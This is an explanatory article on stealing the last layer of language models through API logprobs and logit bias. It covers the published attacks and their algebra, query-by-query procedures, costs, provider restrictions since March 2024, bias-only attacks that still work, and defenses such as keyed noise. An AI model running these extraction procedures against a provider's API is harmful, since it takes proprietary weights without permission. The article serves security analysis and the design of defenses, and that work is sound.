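# Restricting Logprobs and Logit Bias in Language Model APIs as a Defense Against Model Stealing

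## How can a model's output scores reveal its last layer?

A language model API lets customers send text to a model on the provider's computers and get the model's output back. The provider keeps the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, secret. Many providers also don't disclose the model's design. OpenAI, for example, left GPT-4's size and architecture out of its technical report, citing competition and safety. Model stealing, or model extraction, means learning a model's weights, or copying its behavior, by querying it.

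In 2023, several APIs returned some of the model's scores for candidate next words along with its text, and let customers adjust those scores. Two research groups independently found that these two features together reveal a hidden model's internal width. One group, mostly at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, also copied the whole last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20 (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). The other group was at the University of Southern California (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*).

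### Scores, probabilities and the two API features

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it knows: 32,000 for Meta's first LLaMA models, about 100,000 for GPT-4. Given a prompt, the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

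p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_l)),

where l is the size of the vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels. An outsider who sees only probabilities can therefore learn the differences between logits and never their absolute level.

APIs usually report a token's probability as its logarithm, called a logprob. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and lower values mean the token is less likely. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a model has to classify the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut" under one of four topics. The token "Art" got a logprob of −0.028 (97%), and "Sports" got −4.278 (1.4%). At the time, developers could request logprobs for at most the five most likely tokens at each position. APIs usually offer logprobs in this form, called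 top-k logprobs, where k is the number of tokens returned (here, up to 5).

The other feature is logit bias, which adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. OpenAI allows values from −100 to 100. In an example on its help page, a bias of −100 on "time" keeps a model from finishing "Once upon a" with that word. When Carlini and colleagues did their work, one request could bias up to 300 tokens.

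### Why the logits give away the hidden dimension

Nearly all current language models end in the same way. The network works the prompt into a vector of h numbers, and then multiplies that vector by a matrix W with one row per token and h columns:

logits = W × hidden vector.

W is the last layer, also called the output projection or softmax matrix. The hidden dimension, or width, h, is far smaller than the vocabulary. For example, both open-weight models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) have an h of 2,880 and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

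For example, suppose a model has three tokens and h = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Whatever the hidden vector is, the third logit equals the sum of the first two, so the logits always lie on one plane in three-dimensional space. Somebody who had never seen W could collect a few sets of logits and work out from them that h is 2. Likewise, the 201,088 logits in the gpt-oss models can vary in only 2,880 independent directions.

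Researchers knew this limit on the logits' dimension as the "softmax bottleneck" well before anyone used it to steal models, and worried mostly that it restricted what a model can express. It applies to logprobs almost unchanged. As *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) explains, taking logprobs shifts each set of logits by a constant, which adds at most one dimension. Subtracting the average from each set of logprobs removes that dimension.

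To measure the hidden dimension h, an attacker sends more than h different prompts and collects the resulting logit vectors as the columns of a matrix Q. Each column is the last layer's weight matrix W times a hidden vector, so Q = W × H, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors. The rank of Q (its number of linearly independent columns) therefore cannot exceed h. It equals h if the hidden vectors span all h dimensions and the columns of W are linearly independent.

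Computers round numbers, so no column of Q is ever an exact combination of the others, and the attacker must instead estimate the width from Q's singular values. These measure how far the columns spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The first h singular values are substantial and the rest are little more than rounding error, so the attacker looks for where the values fall most steeply. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and found the width exactly, or missed it by one, on five. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they got 757 instead of the official 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions at ordinary precision. The method finds the number of dimensions in use, which need not match the number in a configuration file. It needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens per prompt, so finding the width costs much less than finding the layer.

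### Why W comes back in the wrong coordinates

The singular value decomposition also gives W, up to multiplication by an h-by-h matrix G that the attacker does not know. It splits Q into U × Σ × Vᵀ, and U × Σ equals W × G.

No further querying will reveal G. Suppose one model has the last layer W, and a second has the last layer W × G and hidden vectors equal to the first model's multiplied by the inverse of G. The two G's cancel, so the models produce the same logits on every prompt. Carlini and colleagues proved that such a second model always exists for the usual transformer designs (the transformer is the type of network behind most language models). G is much smaller than W, with about 8.3 million entries compared with about 579 million in a model shaped like gpt-oss. Not knowing G matters more when the thief tries to use the stolen layer, because the rest of the model works in coordinates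 that the thief does not have.

Most models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last layer, so the hidden vectors lie on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). Fitting that ellipsoid reduces the unknown G to a rotation, possibly with a reflection, which roughly halves the number of unknown values. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) did this in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* for a model with one million parameters and h = 64. But the number of queries grows a little faster than h³ and the computing time grows as h⁶, which is about 5 × 10²¹ for h = 4,096, and they judged the method infeasible for production models. Even a successful fit would leave the rotation unknown because, as Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, rotating W one way and the hidden vectors the other leaves every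 output the same.

### How five logprobs at a time yield every logit

All of this assumes that the attacker can see the full list of logits, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned it. The attacker had five logprobs per position and a logit bias. That is enough, by the following procedure:

1. Send a prompt with no bias and note the likeliest token. Call it R, the reference.
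2. Send the same prompt again with a large bias B on four other tokens. If B is big enough, those four jump into the top five, and R takes the remaining place.
3. From the five logprobs that come back, work out how far each of the four tokens' original logits lies below R's.
4. Move on to the next four tokens, until the whole vocabulary is done.
5. Repeat with new prompts until there are more than h of them.

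Step 3 takes a line of algebra. Write y for a logprob in the biased reply, and S for the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the bias. For a promoted token i and for the reference,

y_i = z_i + B − log S

y_R = z_R − log S.

The attacker does not know log S, but it is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

If z_R = 5, z_i = 1 and B = 10, the bias raises token i's logit from 1 to 11. If these were the only two tokens, log S would be about 11.0025, so the API would return y_i ≈ −0.0025 and y_R ≈ −6.0025. The difference y_R − y_i is −6, and adding the bias of 10 gives 4, which equals z_R − z_i. Other tokens would lower both logprobs by the same amount, so the difference would stay the same.

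The version of Carlini and colleagues' paper published at ICML, a machine learning conference, has a minus sign before B. This is an error, since it would give −16 here. Finlayson and colleagues derive the same step using probabilities in their equation 3, and their result agrees with the plus sign.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one full set of logits takes 25,000 requests, and the attacker needs thousands of sets. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests by giving one token x a larger bias than the four they wanted to measure, so that the model wrote x repeatedly. The API returned five logprobs at each position, and each position counts as a new prompt (the original, the original plus x, the original plus two x's, and so on), so a single request yielded four logits for each of many prompts. They also tried using all five logprobs without reserving one for the reference,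 which is more efficient in theory but was numerically unstable in practice. It needed 0.64 requests per logit and recovered 11.5 bits of precision, compared with 0.25 requests and 23 bits for the plain method.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API did not always give the same answer to the same request. They suspected that slightly different machines were handling the requests. To tell the replies apart, they biased only three tokens per request and left the top two alone. Biasing other tokens does not change the gap between the top two logprobs, so the gap identifies which variant produced the reply, and the attacker can sort the replies accordingly. This method takes more requests, about 133,000 per full set of logits in their worked estimate with four variants.

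### What the two groups recovered

Before 2024, attacks that recovered exact weights worked only on small networks with one simple type of activation function. They started at the input and relied on feeding in arbitrary numbers, which a model that accepts only tokens does not allow. Carlini and colleagues started at the output instead. In a web post with the same title as their paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they say they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on commercial APIs. OpenAI gave them permission to try it on five models.

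| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. It asked the group not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then in wide use. For ada and babbage, the group also compared the stolen layer with the real one, using the G that best aligned them. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in the group's tests on open models.

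One sentence in the paper says the full-layer attack works on all five models, but the notes to its results state that the group did not implement it for the lower three, to keep those weights secure. In the last column, the $2,000 that the abstract quotes for gpt-3.5-turbo is therefore a projection from the model's size. The projection is credible because the full attack needs the same kind of query as the width measurement, only more of them, but nobody has publicly shown that they extracted that layer. Google and OpenAI changed their APIs before the paper came out, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) reports that major models no longer offer the queries the attack relied on.

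Finlayson and colleagues had no inside confirmation of their result. They first tested their method on open models from the Pythia family, with widths from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at each model's known width. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 sets of outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, version 0125, and put the cost at under $1,000. The drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. They treated this as an upper limit on the width because faulty outputs can only add dimensions. For example, 504 corrupted sets would make a width of 4,096 look like 4,600. They guessed that the width was 4,096 because it is a power of two, which designers traditionally favor.

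The first half of that reasoning is sound. The second half is weaker, because OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, gpt-oss has 2,880, and some LLaMA models have 5,120 or 6,656. The other group's work doesn't settle the question either, because the widths OpenAI confirmed are for two other versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and are not public. The measured width of this model was "at most about 4,650", so 4,096 remains a plausible guess.

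### What the last layer is worth to a thief

The width is a clue to the total size of the model. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with h = 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters (individual weights), and inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. They added that the total could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, a design with many alternative blocks of weights, only a few of which are used at a time. Even mixtures of experts with the same width can differ greatly in size. The two gpt-oss models both have a width of 2,880, but one has 116.8 billion parameters and the other 20.9 billion.

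The layer is a small part of the whole model. W would hold about 0.5% of the parameters in a model shaped like the larger gpt-oss, and about 2.8% in one shaped like the smaller.

The singular values also reveal which of two common normalization methods the model uses. Once an attacker has mapped the h-dimensional space, h logits are enough to calculate all the others in any later output. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this reduces the requests needed for a full output from at least 20,000 to about 800. The map also works as a signature of the model, so a customer could check which model an API is serving or detect an unannounced update. They thought this was useful enough to customers, and the harm to providers small enough, that providers didn't need to change their APIs. Carlini and colleagues were more worried about what such attacks might lead to, but they also saw no immediate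 practical consequence of knowing the layer.

The attack does not recover the rest of the network, because it depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication and the layers below contain nonlinear operations. The group concedes in its web post that one such operation is enough to break the argument, and answers "probably not" to whether the attack could be extended to the entire model.

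Khilar argues that a model's outputs cannot uniquely identify its lower layers, because many different lower layers produce exactly the same outputs. In a toy network, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one lower matrix could change without affecting any output. That share follows from the toy's design, in which the inputs fill only 8 of 64 dimensions, so it is not an estimate for real models. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic architectures as an open problem.

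Logits may hold more structure than the last layer accounts for. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices of logits from open models, with prompts as rows and possible continuations as columns. These matrices were also close to low rank, which the last layer alone does not explain. The researchers could produce a coherent continuation of one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated, nonsensical prompts. They also proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a model from logit queries if it belongs to an idealized class whose matrices are exactly low rank. Real models fit that description only approximately, and the experiment did not produce a working copy because the original model still had to answer the nonsensical prompts.

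## What did providers change, and what did developers lose?

In 2023, before anyone told it about the attack on the last layer, OpenAI stopped customers from combining two API features, echo and logprobs, although each still worked alone. Echo makes the reply repeat the customer's prompt before the new text. Together with logprobs, it gave customers a logprob for every token of a text they had written, so they could measure how probable that text was under the model. The combination would also have helped an attacker, because one long prompt would have yielded logprobs after each of its prefixes. Carlini and colleagues explain that, without it, they had to make the model write the same token repeatedly.

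### The changes of March 2024

Carlini and colleagues had a working attack in November 2023. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable, plus several popular services that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. They gave the companies the customary 90 days. Google then changed its API, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Finlayson and colleagues had finished collecting their outputs on February 19, about two weeks before OpenAI blocked the method.

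Carlini and colleagues write in their web post that Google and OpenAI both limited queries that use logprobs and logit bias together. The post gives no further detail about Google's version. Most of the group worked at Google DeepMind, so they were well placed to know what Google did.

OpenAI's customers worked out more of the details themselves. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user explained that a bias of −100 would remove a token from the returned list. A later reply reported that this had stopped working as of March 4. The same user had noticed that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs per position instead of 5.

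### Why showing more logprobs gave away less

Before the change, the API returned logprobs that included the effect of the customer's logit bias. Users report that the API now calculates logprobs from the original logits, and that the bias affects only which token the model writes.

For example, suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a customer bans the first with a bias of −100. The old API would have reported about 75% and 25% for the remaining two. The new one reports the original 60%, 30% and 10%, even though the model will output only the second or third token.

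The original attack used logit bias to make the API return logprobs for new tokens. Now the API returns the same 20 tokens for a given prompt whatever the bias. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that is 0.02% of the logits. The 20 most likely tokens also differ from prompt to prompt, whereas the attacker needs logits for the same set of tokens every time. That set must be slightly larger than the model's hidden dimension, so a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would require more than 4,096 tokens. The bias still changes which token the model writes, so the attack remains possible but costs more.

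### What the APIs allow now

OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before they answer, came with much broader limits. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, and its documentation, which covers models up to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), lists logprobs, top-k logprobs and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models. The list doesn't include a reason. Fear of theft can't explain all of the limits, because the list also includes max_tokens, which only caps the length of a reply.

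From GPT-5.1 onward, many of OpenAI's reasoning models let customers turn reasoning off by setting "reasoning effort" to "none". OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from a request unless its effort is "none", which implies that logprobs are available when reasoning is off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" option, and OpenAI also lists it for the older GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have it, so customers can't get logprobs from them. The guide doesn't list logit bias among the settings to remove, so it is unclear whether GPT-6 models accept it.

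Users who tried logprobs with reasoning turned off got mixed results. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and each returned the logprob of the token it generated. GPT-5.1 also returned the five most likely tokens, but the other three gave a server error when asked for two or more. Another user later got the top 20 tokens from GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The errors were probably faults rather than a deliberate restriction, because OpenAI's API has a separate error message for models that don't support logprobs.

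Elsewhere the rules vary:

- **Anthropic** never offered logit bias, according to Carlini and colleagues' 2024 post, and so was never open to this attack.
- **Google** runs an interface for Gemini that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API. A reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, told a user of Gemini 2.0 Flash that this interface did not yet support logprobs. The reply does not cover Gemini's native API.
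- **xAI** returned 8 logprobs per position on all its available models in a 2025 survey. Azure and Fireworks AI returned 5.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) reported that survey in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers (an endpoint is one model served by one provider). Of the 710 that answered, 164, or 23%, returned logprobs when asked. The providers other than the three companies above returned 20. The endpoints included OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen. Anyone can download open-weight models, so their providers have no last layer to hide, and the 23% is weak evidence of how companies treat their secret models.

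Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) wrote in *What do your logits know?* that many frontier APIs expose the top 20 logprobs. They asked models that read images a yes-or-no question about a picture, and found that the top logits for the one-word answer also revealed details the question hadn't asked about, such as an object's size or material. A provider could therefore have reasons besides protecting its weights to hide logprobs.

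### What developers lost

Developers often use logprobs as confidence scores. A program that sorts support messages, for example, can act on a label with a probability of 97% but send the message to a person if the probability is 60%. Logprobs can also give a rougher confidence score for answers from retrieval systems, which find relevant documents and have a model answer from them. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who scored answers this way had to remove the feature when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked for another method. A developer on Azure wanted the same scores from a GPT-4 model but got only errors, although the documentation listed the logprobs setting (*does gpt 4 1106 preview support logprobs*).

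Developers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but this is expensive. If a model picks a label 97% of the time, 100 requests will estimate that figure with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, while a single logprob gives it directly. Developers could also move to a later model and turn its reasoning off, but they would lose some accuracy on harder questions. Logprobs from a reasoning model would probably be less useful as confidence scores anyway, because the model has usually chosen an answer before it writes the first visible word.

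The developer who started the thread on logit bias wanted to ban some tokens and then sample from the rest, which is still possible with a little arithmetic. In the example above, the customer can drop the banned token and divide each remaining probability by their sum, so the 30% token becomes 30% / (30% + 10%) = 75%. This is in some ways easier than before, because the customer now has 20 tokens to work from instead of 5. The method fails when the customer needs the probability of a token outside the top 20. Logit bias used to reveal that probability, however unlikely the token, but customers now have no direct way to get it.

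Some researchers had used logit bias to read the probabilities of specific words. One was testing how well language models guess an essay writer's gender or sexuality, and the code stopped working in March 2024. OpenAI had emailed some customers about the change, but the researcher had heard nothing and complained that the company had made no announcement. The study could continue because the answer words were almost always among the top few tokens, whose probabilities the API still returned, but a study of rare answers would have been harder to continue.

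Logit bias is useful even without logprobs. According to Microsoft's documentation, values between −1 and 1 slightly raise or lower a token's probability, while a value near 100 effectively forces the model to write it. A customer can also ban the token that marks the end of a text, so that the model keeps writing. Carlini and colleagues list constrained generation and a cheap way to imitate fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) among the legitimate uses. To imitate fine-tuning, a developer fine-tunes a small model, measures how its logits changed, and adds the same changes to the logits of a large model.

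The March 2024 change didn't affect any of this, because bias still steers the model's choice of token. Developers lost it with the reasoning models that reject logit bias. Other features now replace part of what logit bias did. GPT-6 supports Structured Outputs, which makes replies follow a format the developer specifies, and GPT-5 models can follow a custom grammar. These features are better than logit bias for a program that needs its data in a fixed form, but they don't let a developer make a word slightly more or less likely.

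### Checking up on a provider

Customers also lost a way to audit the provider by using the subspace that a model's logits occupy as the model's signature. Finlayson and colleagues tested how distinctive this signature is by comparing an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, with the subspaces of several checkpoints. The output fitted only the subspace of its own checkpoint, not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after.

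By tracking both the outputs and the subspace, a customer could learn what kind of change a provider had made:

| What changed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Neither the outputs nor the subspace | No update |
| The outputs, but not the subspace | A new hidden prompt, or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone |
| The subspace, by a low-rank amount | A LoRA update |
| The subspace as a whole | Full fine-tuning |

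LoRA fine-tunes a model with little compute by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so the last layer W becomes W + AB. Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient way of detecting this to future work, so the third row is more a proposal than a working test. The subspace could also reveal that a company was selling access to an open model in violation of its license, even if a hidden prompt disguised the model. But the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

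All of these checks need logits for far more than 20 tokens, so the restriction that stopped the original attack also removed the efficient way to run them. Finlayson and colleagues also warned that removing logit bias could make an API much less useful. Their case for openness is strongest on unannounced updates, which customers have good reason to worry about. In 2025, for example, infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

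Customers can still use ordinary logprobs to detect that something has changed, though not what. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues' method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the top logprobs. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method collects a batch of replies and compares each token's average logprob with that from an earlier batch. A permutation test then estimates how often randomly shuffling the replies between the two batches would produce a difference that large.

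One test compared three ways of detecting changes to a model, using 290 altered versions of five open models. Each method's score was the chance that a changed model looked more different than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Logprobs scored 0.915, repeated algebra exam questions scored 0.878, and comparing samples of ordinary text scored 0.670. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with logprobs, $332 with the exam questions, and $146 with the text samples. The logprob method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though LoRA updates were harder to detect.

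The group then watched 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None were on OpenAI's own endpoints. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Some of the 37 may be harmless. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens' spelling changed, which suggests a small change in how the provider converts tokens to text.

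This kind of monitoring depends on the provider's cooperation. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests made through OpenRouter for fewer than 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models, at least when logprobs were enabled. It didn't impose this minimum on its own API. The minimum makes each check longer and more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

Because so few endpoints return logprobs, some of the same researchers developed a method of detecting model changes that needs only the model's text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the model's two most likely tokens are almost tied. They send random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, where a model should always write its most likely token, and keep those that produce different replies. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break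 the tie, which shifts the mix of replies. On most of the commercial APIs they tried, finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method was about as accurate as the best ones that use logprobs, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

Neither method works as designed on GPT-6 Astra. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to remove both the temperature setting and logprobs whenever reasoning is on, and Astra's reasoning is always on. Customers can still check whether Astra has changed by giving it exam questions or comparing samples of its text, but these methods cost far more and did worse in the 2025 tests.

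## Can the last layer still be recovered under the restrictions?

An attacker can still recover the last layer without logprobs if the API accepts logit bias and returns the most likely token on request. The best published method takes about 15 times as many queries as the original attack. All known attacks need logit bias, so removing it is the most effective restriction.

### Returning fewer logprobs

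Returning fewer logprobs gives little protection if they still reflect the customer's logit bias. Carlini and colleagues showed this for a hypothetical API that returns only the top token's logprob and allows no bias except −1. Lowering the logit of a token t by 1 shifts some of its probability to the other tokens. An attacker can calculate how probable t was from the increase in the top token's logprob.

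Write y_0 for the top token's logprob without bias, y_1 for its logprob with a bias of −1 on t, and p for t's original probability. Then

p = (exp(y_0 − y_1) − 1) / (1/e − 1).

If p is 1%, the top token's logprob rises by about 0.0063. (The main text of the paper calls the result a logprob, but the derivation in its appendix shows that it is a probability, so the attacker still has to take the logarithm.)

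The method is imprecise for rare tokens. If t has a probability of one in a million, the top token's logprob rises by about 0.0000006. For a logprob between −0.5 and −1, that is only about ten times the smallest difference a 32-bit floating-point number can represent, and most of the vocabulary is even rarer. In the group's tests, the method recovered 6.1 bits of precision per logit, compared with 23 for the original attack. If the API allows larger biases, the attacker can avoid this problem by increasing t's bias until t is the top token, then calculating its original logprob from the biased one.

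This method no longer works on OpenAI's API because the returned logprobs no longer include the bias. An attacker could still collect 20 unbiased logprobs for each of a million prompts, but couldn't use linear algebra to recover the last layer from them. Each prompt has its own unknown hidden vector, so with h = 4,096 it adds 4,096 unknowns but only 20 equations, and almost any last layer would fit the data.

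### Reading logits from the chosen token

The bias still affects which token the model writes, which is enough for a slower attack. At a temperature of 0, a model always writes the token with the highest logit, so the attacker can raise the bias on another token until the model writes that one instead. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two logits. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used this method to reconstruct hidden prompts.

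Binary search finds that bias quickly. Suppose the top token R has a logit of 5 and token i has a logit of 1, and the attacker knows that the gap is between 0 and 10. With a bias of 5 on i, the model outputs i, so the gap is at most 5. It outputs R at 2.5 and again at 3.75, then i at 4.375, so the gap is between 3.75 and 4.375. Each further query halves that range.

This bias-only attack takes one query per token for each bit of precision. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering one full set of logits takes 800,000 calls, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a maximum bias of 100 and a precision of one millionth. They use a base-10 logarithm, which gives 8 steps per token. Halving a range of 100 down to one millionth takes about 27 steps, so the attack actually needs about 2.7 million calls.

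Carlini and colleagues made the attack faster by biasing many tokens in each query. If the model writes token k, k's biased logit is at least as high as every other token's, so one reply gives many inequalities. The attacker keeps an upper and a lower limit for each logit and tightens them after every reply. The group first set the biases using the midpoint of each token's range. This wasted queries because the model usually wrote the tokens with the widest ranges. Giving every token a more equal chance of being written reduced the number of queries per logit from 5.4 to 3.7.

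| Attack | What the API must return | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Queries to find a width of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Five biased logprobs | 23.0 | 0.25 | 4.2 million |
| Bias of −1 | One biased logprob | 6.1 | 1.0 | 17 million |
| Binary search | The chosen token | 7.2 | 10.0 | 168 million |
| Many tokens, midpoint biases | The chosen token | 15.7 | 5.4 | 91 million |
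| Many tokens, balanced biases | The chosen token | 18.0 | 3.7 | 62 million |

The last column follows from the number of logits needed, about 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million. Recovering the whole last layer of a model with a 100,000-token vocabulary takes about 410 million logits, and the best bias-only attack needs about 1.5 billion queries to get them.

Attacks probably can't improve much on 3.7 queries per logit. A reply that names one of 300 tokens carries at most about 8.2 bits of information. If logits were independent and spread evenly over a range of 100, any method would need at least about 3 queries per logit to reach 18 bits of precision. Real logits aren't independent, because they all follow from the same h numbers, so a cleverer attack might still beat that limit.

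Price alone might not stop an attacker. Finlayson and colleagues' estimates for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo in 2024 imply about $5 per million calls. At that price, the best bias-only attack would find the width for about $310 and the whole layer for about $7,600. Carlini and colleagues' estimate was higher, at $8,000 for the layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 with logprobs, which would rise to about $120,000 without them. The number of requests is a bigger obstacle, because at 100 queries per second the bias-only attack would need a week to find the width and almost six months to recover the layer.

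Finlayson and colleagues called limits on logprobs "theoretically insufficient" because the bias-only attack gets around them. They also point out that only one attacker has to map the model's outputs. That attacker could publish the map, and others could use it to get full sets of logits much more cheaply until the provider changed the last layer.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, noted that OpenAI's API still offered everything binary search requires after the change of March 2024: logit bias, a way to make the model always write its likeliest token, and that token's logprob. Their own experiments used Llama models, so this is evidence about the API's features and not a demonstrated theft. They aimed to recover hidden prompts, and got 51% of the test prompts for Llama 2 Chat exactly right, compared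 with 23% for the best earlier method that used logprobs. Binary search doesn't work on reasoning models that reject logit bias.

A provider that wants to keep logit bias could narrow its range. The bias-only attack can't measure a token's logit unless a permitted bias can make that token the top choice. Biases of up to 100 can do this for nearly every token. With a limit of 1, the attacker could raise one token by 1 and lower its rivals by 1, and so measure only tokens whose logits are within about 2 of the highest, usually far fewer than h tokens. Carlini and colleagues don't propose this defense, but it follows from the limits of their attack. Customers could still nudge the model's choice of words, but not force or ban a word.

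### Removing or replacing logit bias

Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings might leak the same information, such as unrestricted temperature and top-k (which limits the model's choice to the k likeliest tokens), but they didn't work out an attack. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal, so rare tokens appear more often and an attacker could count them. But measuring one token's frequency to within 1% takes about 10,000 appearances, so measuring 100,000 tokens would take about a billion replies for a single prompt.

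Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a block list, which only lets customers ban tokens. If the API returns only the most likely token, customers can use bans to learn the order of the tokens but not the gaps between their logits. They write that a block list would prevent the attack, but this depends on how the API calculates logprobs. If it calculates them after applying the ban, then banning a token with probability p raises the top token's logprob by −log(1 − p), which reveals p. To prevent this, the API has to calculate logprobs before applying the ban, as OpenAI now does with logit bias.

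Another option is to limit how many biased queries customers can send for any one prompt. The attacker needs more than h logits for the same prompt, because the unknown hidden vector can account for any set of h or fewer values. If h is 4,096 and each query yields five logits, a limit of 819 queries would keep the attacker just below h. The bias-only attack would get only about 220 logits from the same number of queries. But a limit based on the model's real width would reveal that width, so the provider would have to choose the limit some other way. An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts. To prevent that, the provider would have to record every customer's queries and count them together, which creates a privacy risk.

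Providers could also look for suspicious behavior, such as the same prompt sent thousands of times with different logit biases. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often defeated such detectors, so a reliable one would have to improve on existing methods.

The remaining proposals change the model itself:

- **An extra nonlinear step.** The provider splits the last layer in two and puts a nonlinear operation between the halves. The middle must be wider than the vocabulary, so for 100,000 tokens the second half would have more than 10 billion weights. An ordinary last layer with h = 4,096 has about 410 million.
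- **A different architecture.** Finlayson and colleagues suggest designs whose logits can vary in every direction, such as models that write single bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, far fewer than h. This would stop the attack completely, but the provider would have to train a new model.
- **Fake width.** The provider adds columns to W and feeds small random numbers into them. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768. It hides the width, but the space the attacker recovers still contains the real layer. If the random numbers change with every request, the attacker could probably also average them away.

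### Adding noise

Random noise added to the logits can hide the drop in singular values that reveals the width, but rounding the weights is not enough. When Carlini and colleagues stored LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, the attack found the same width with the same number of queries. They also suggest that coarse weights could help an attacker, because only one version of the stolen layer would consist entirely of permitted values, though finding that version is a very hard problem in general.

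The simplest approach is to draw new noise for every reply, but then the attacker can repeat each request and average the answers. Averaging 100 replies makes the noise ten times smaller and leaves the logits unchanged. Boyle and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on Mistral-7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. They gave the attacker full sets of logits for 10,000 prompts. New noise stopped hiding the width after about 40 repetitions of each request.

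The noise therefore has to be the same each time a prompt is repeated. It also has to differ between prompts, because using the same noise in every reply would add at most one dimension. Boyle and colleagues calculate the noise from the model's final hidden vector and a secret key, using a cryptographic function whose results look random to anyone without the key. They chose not to use the last few tokens of the prompt, which some text watermarking methods use, because an attacker could end every prompt with the same tokens and get the same noise each time.

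Some kinds of noise did not hide the model's width. Multiplying each logit by a random number between 1 and 11 left the width visible, even though it badly damaged the model's output. The group also tried sorting the noise into the same order as the logits, so that likely tokens would stay likely, but the sorted noise had so much of the logits' structure that the width could be found from the noise alone.

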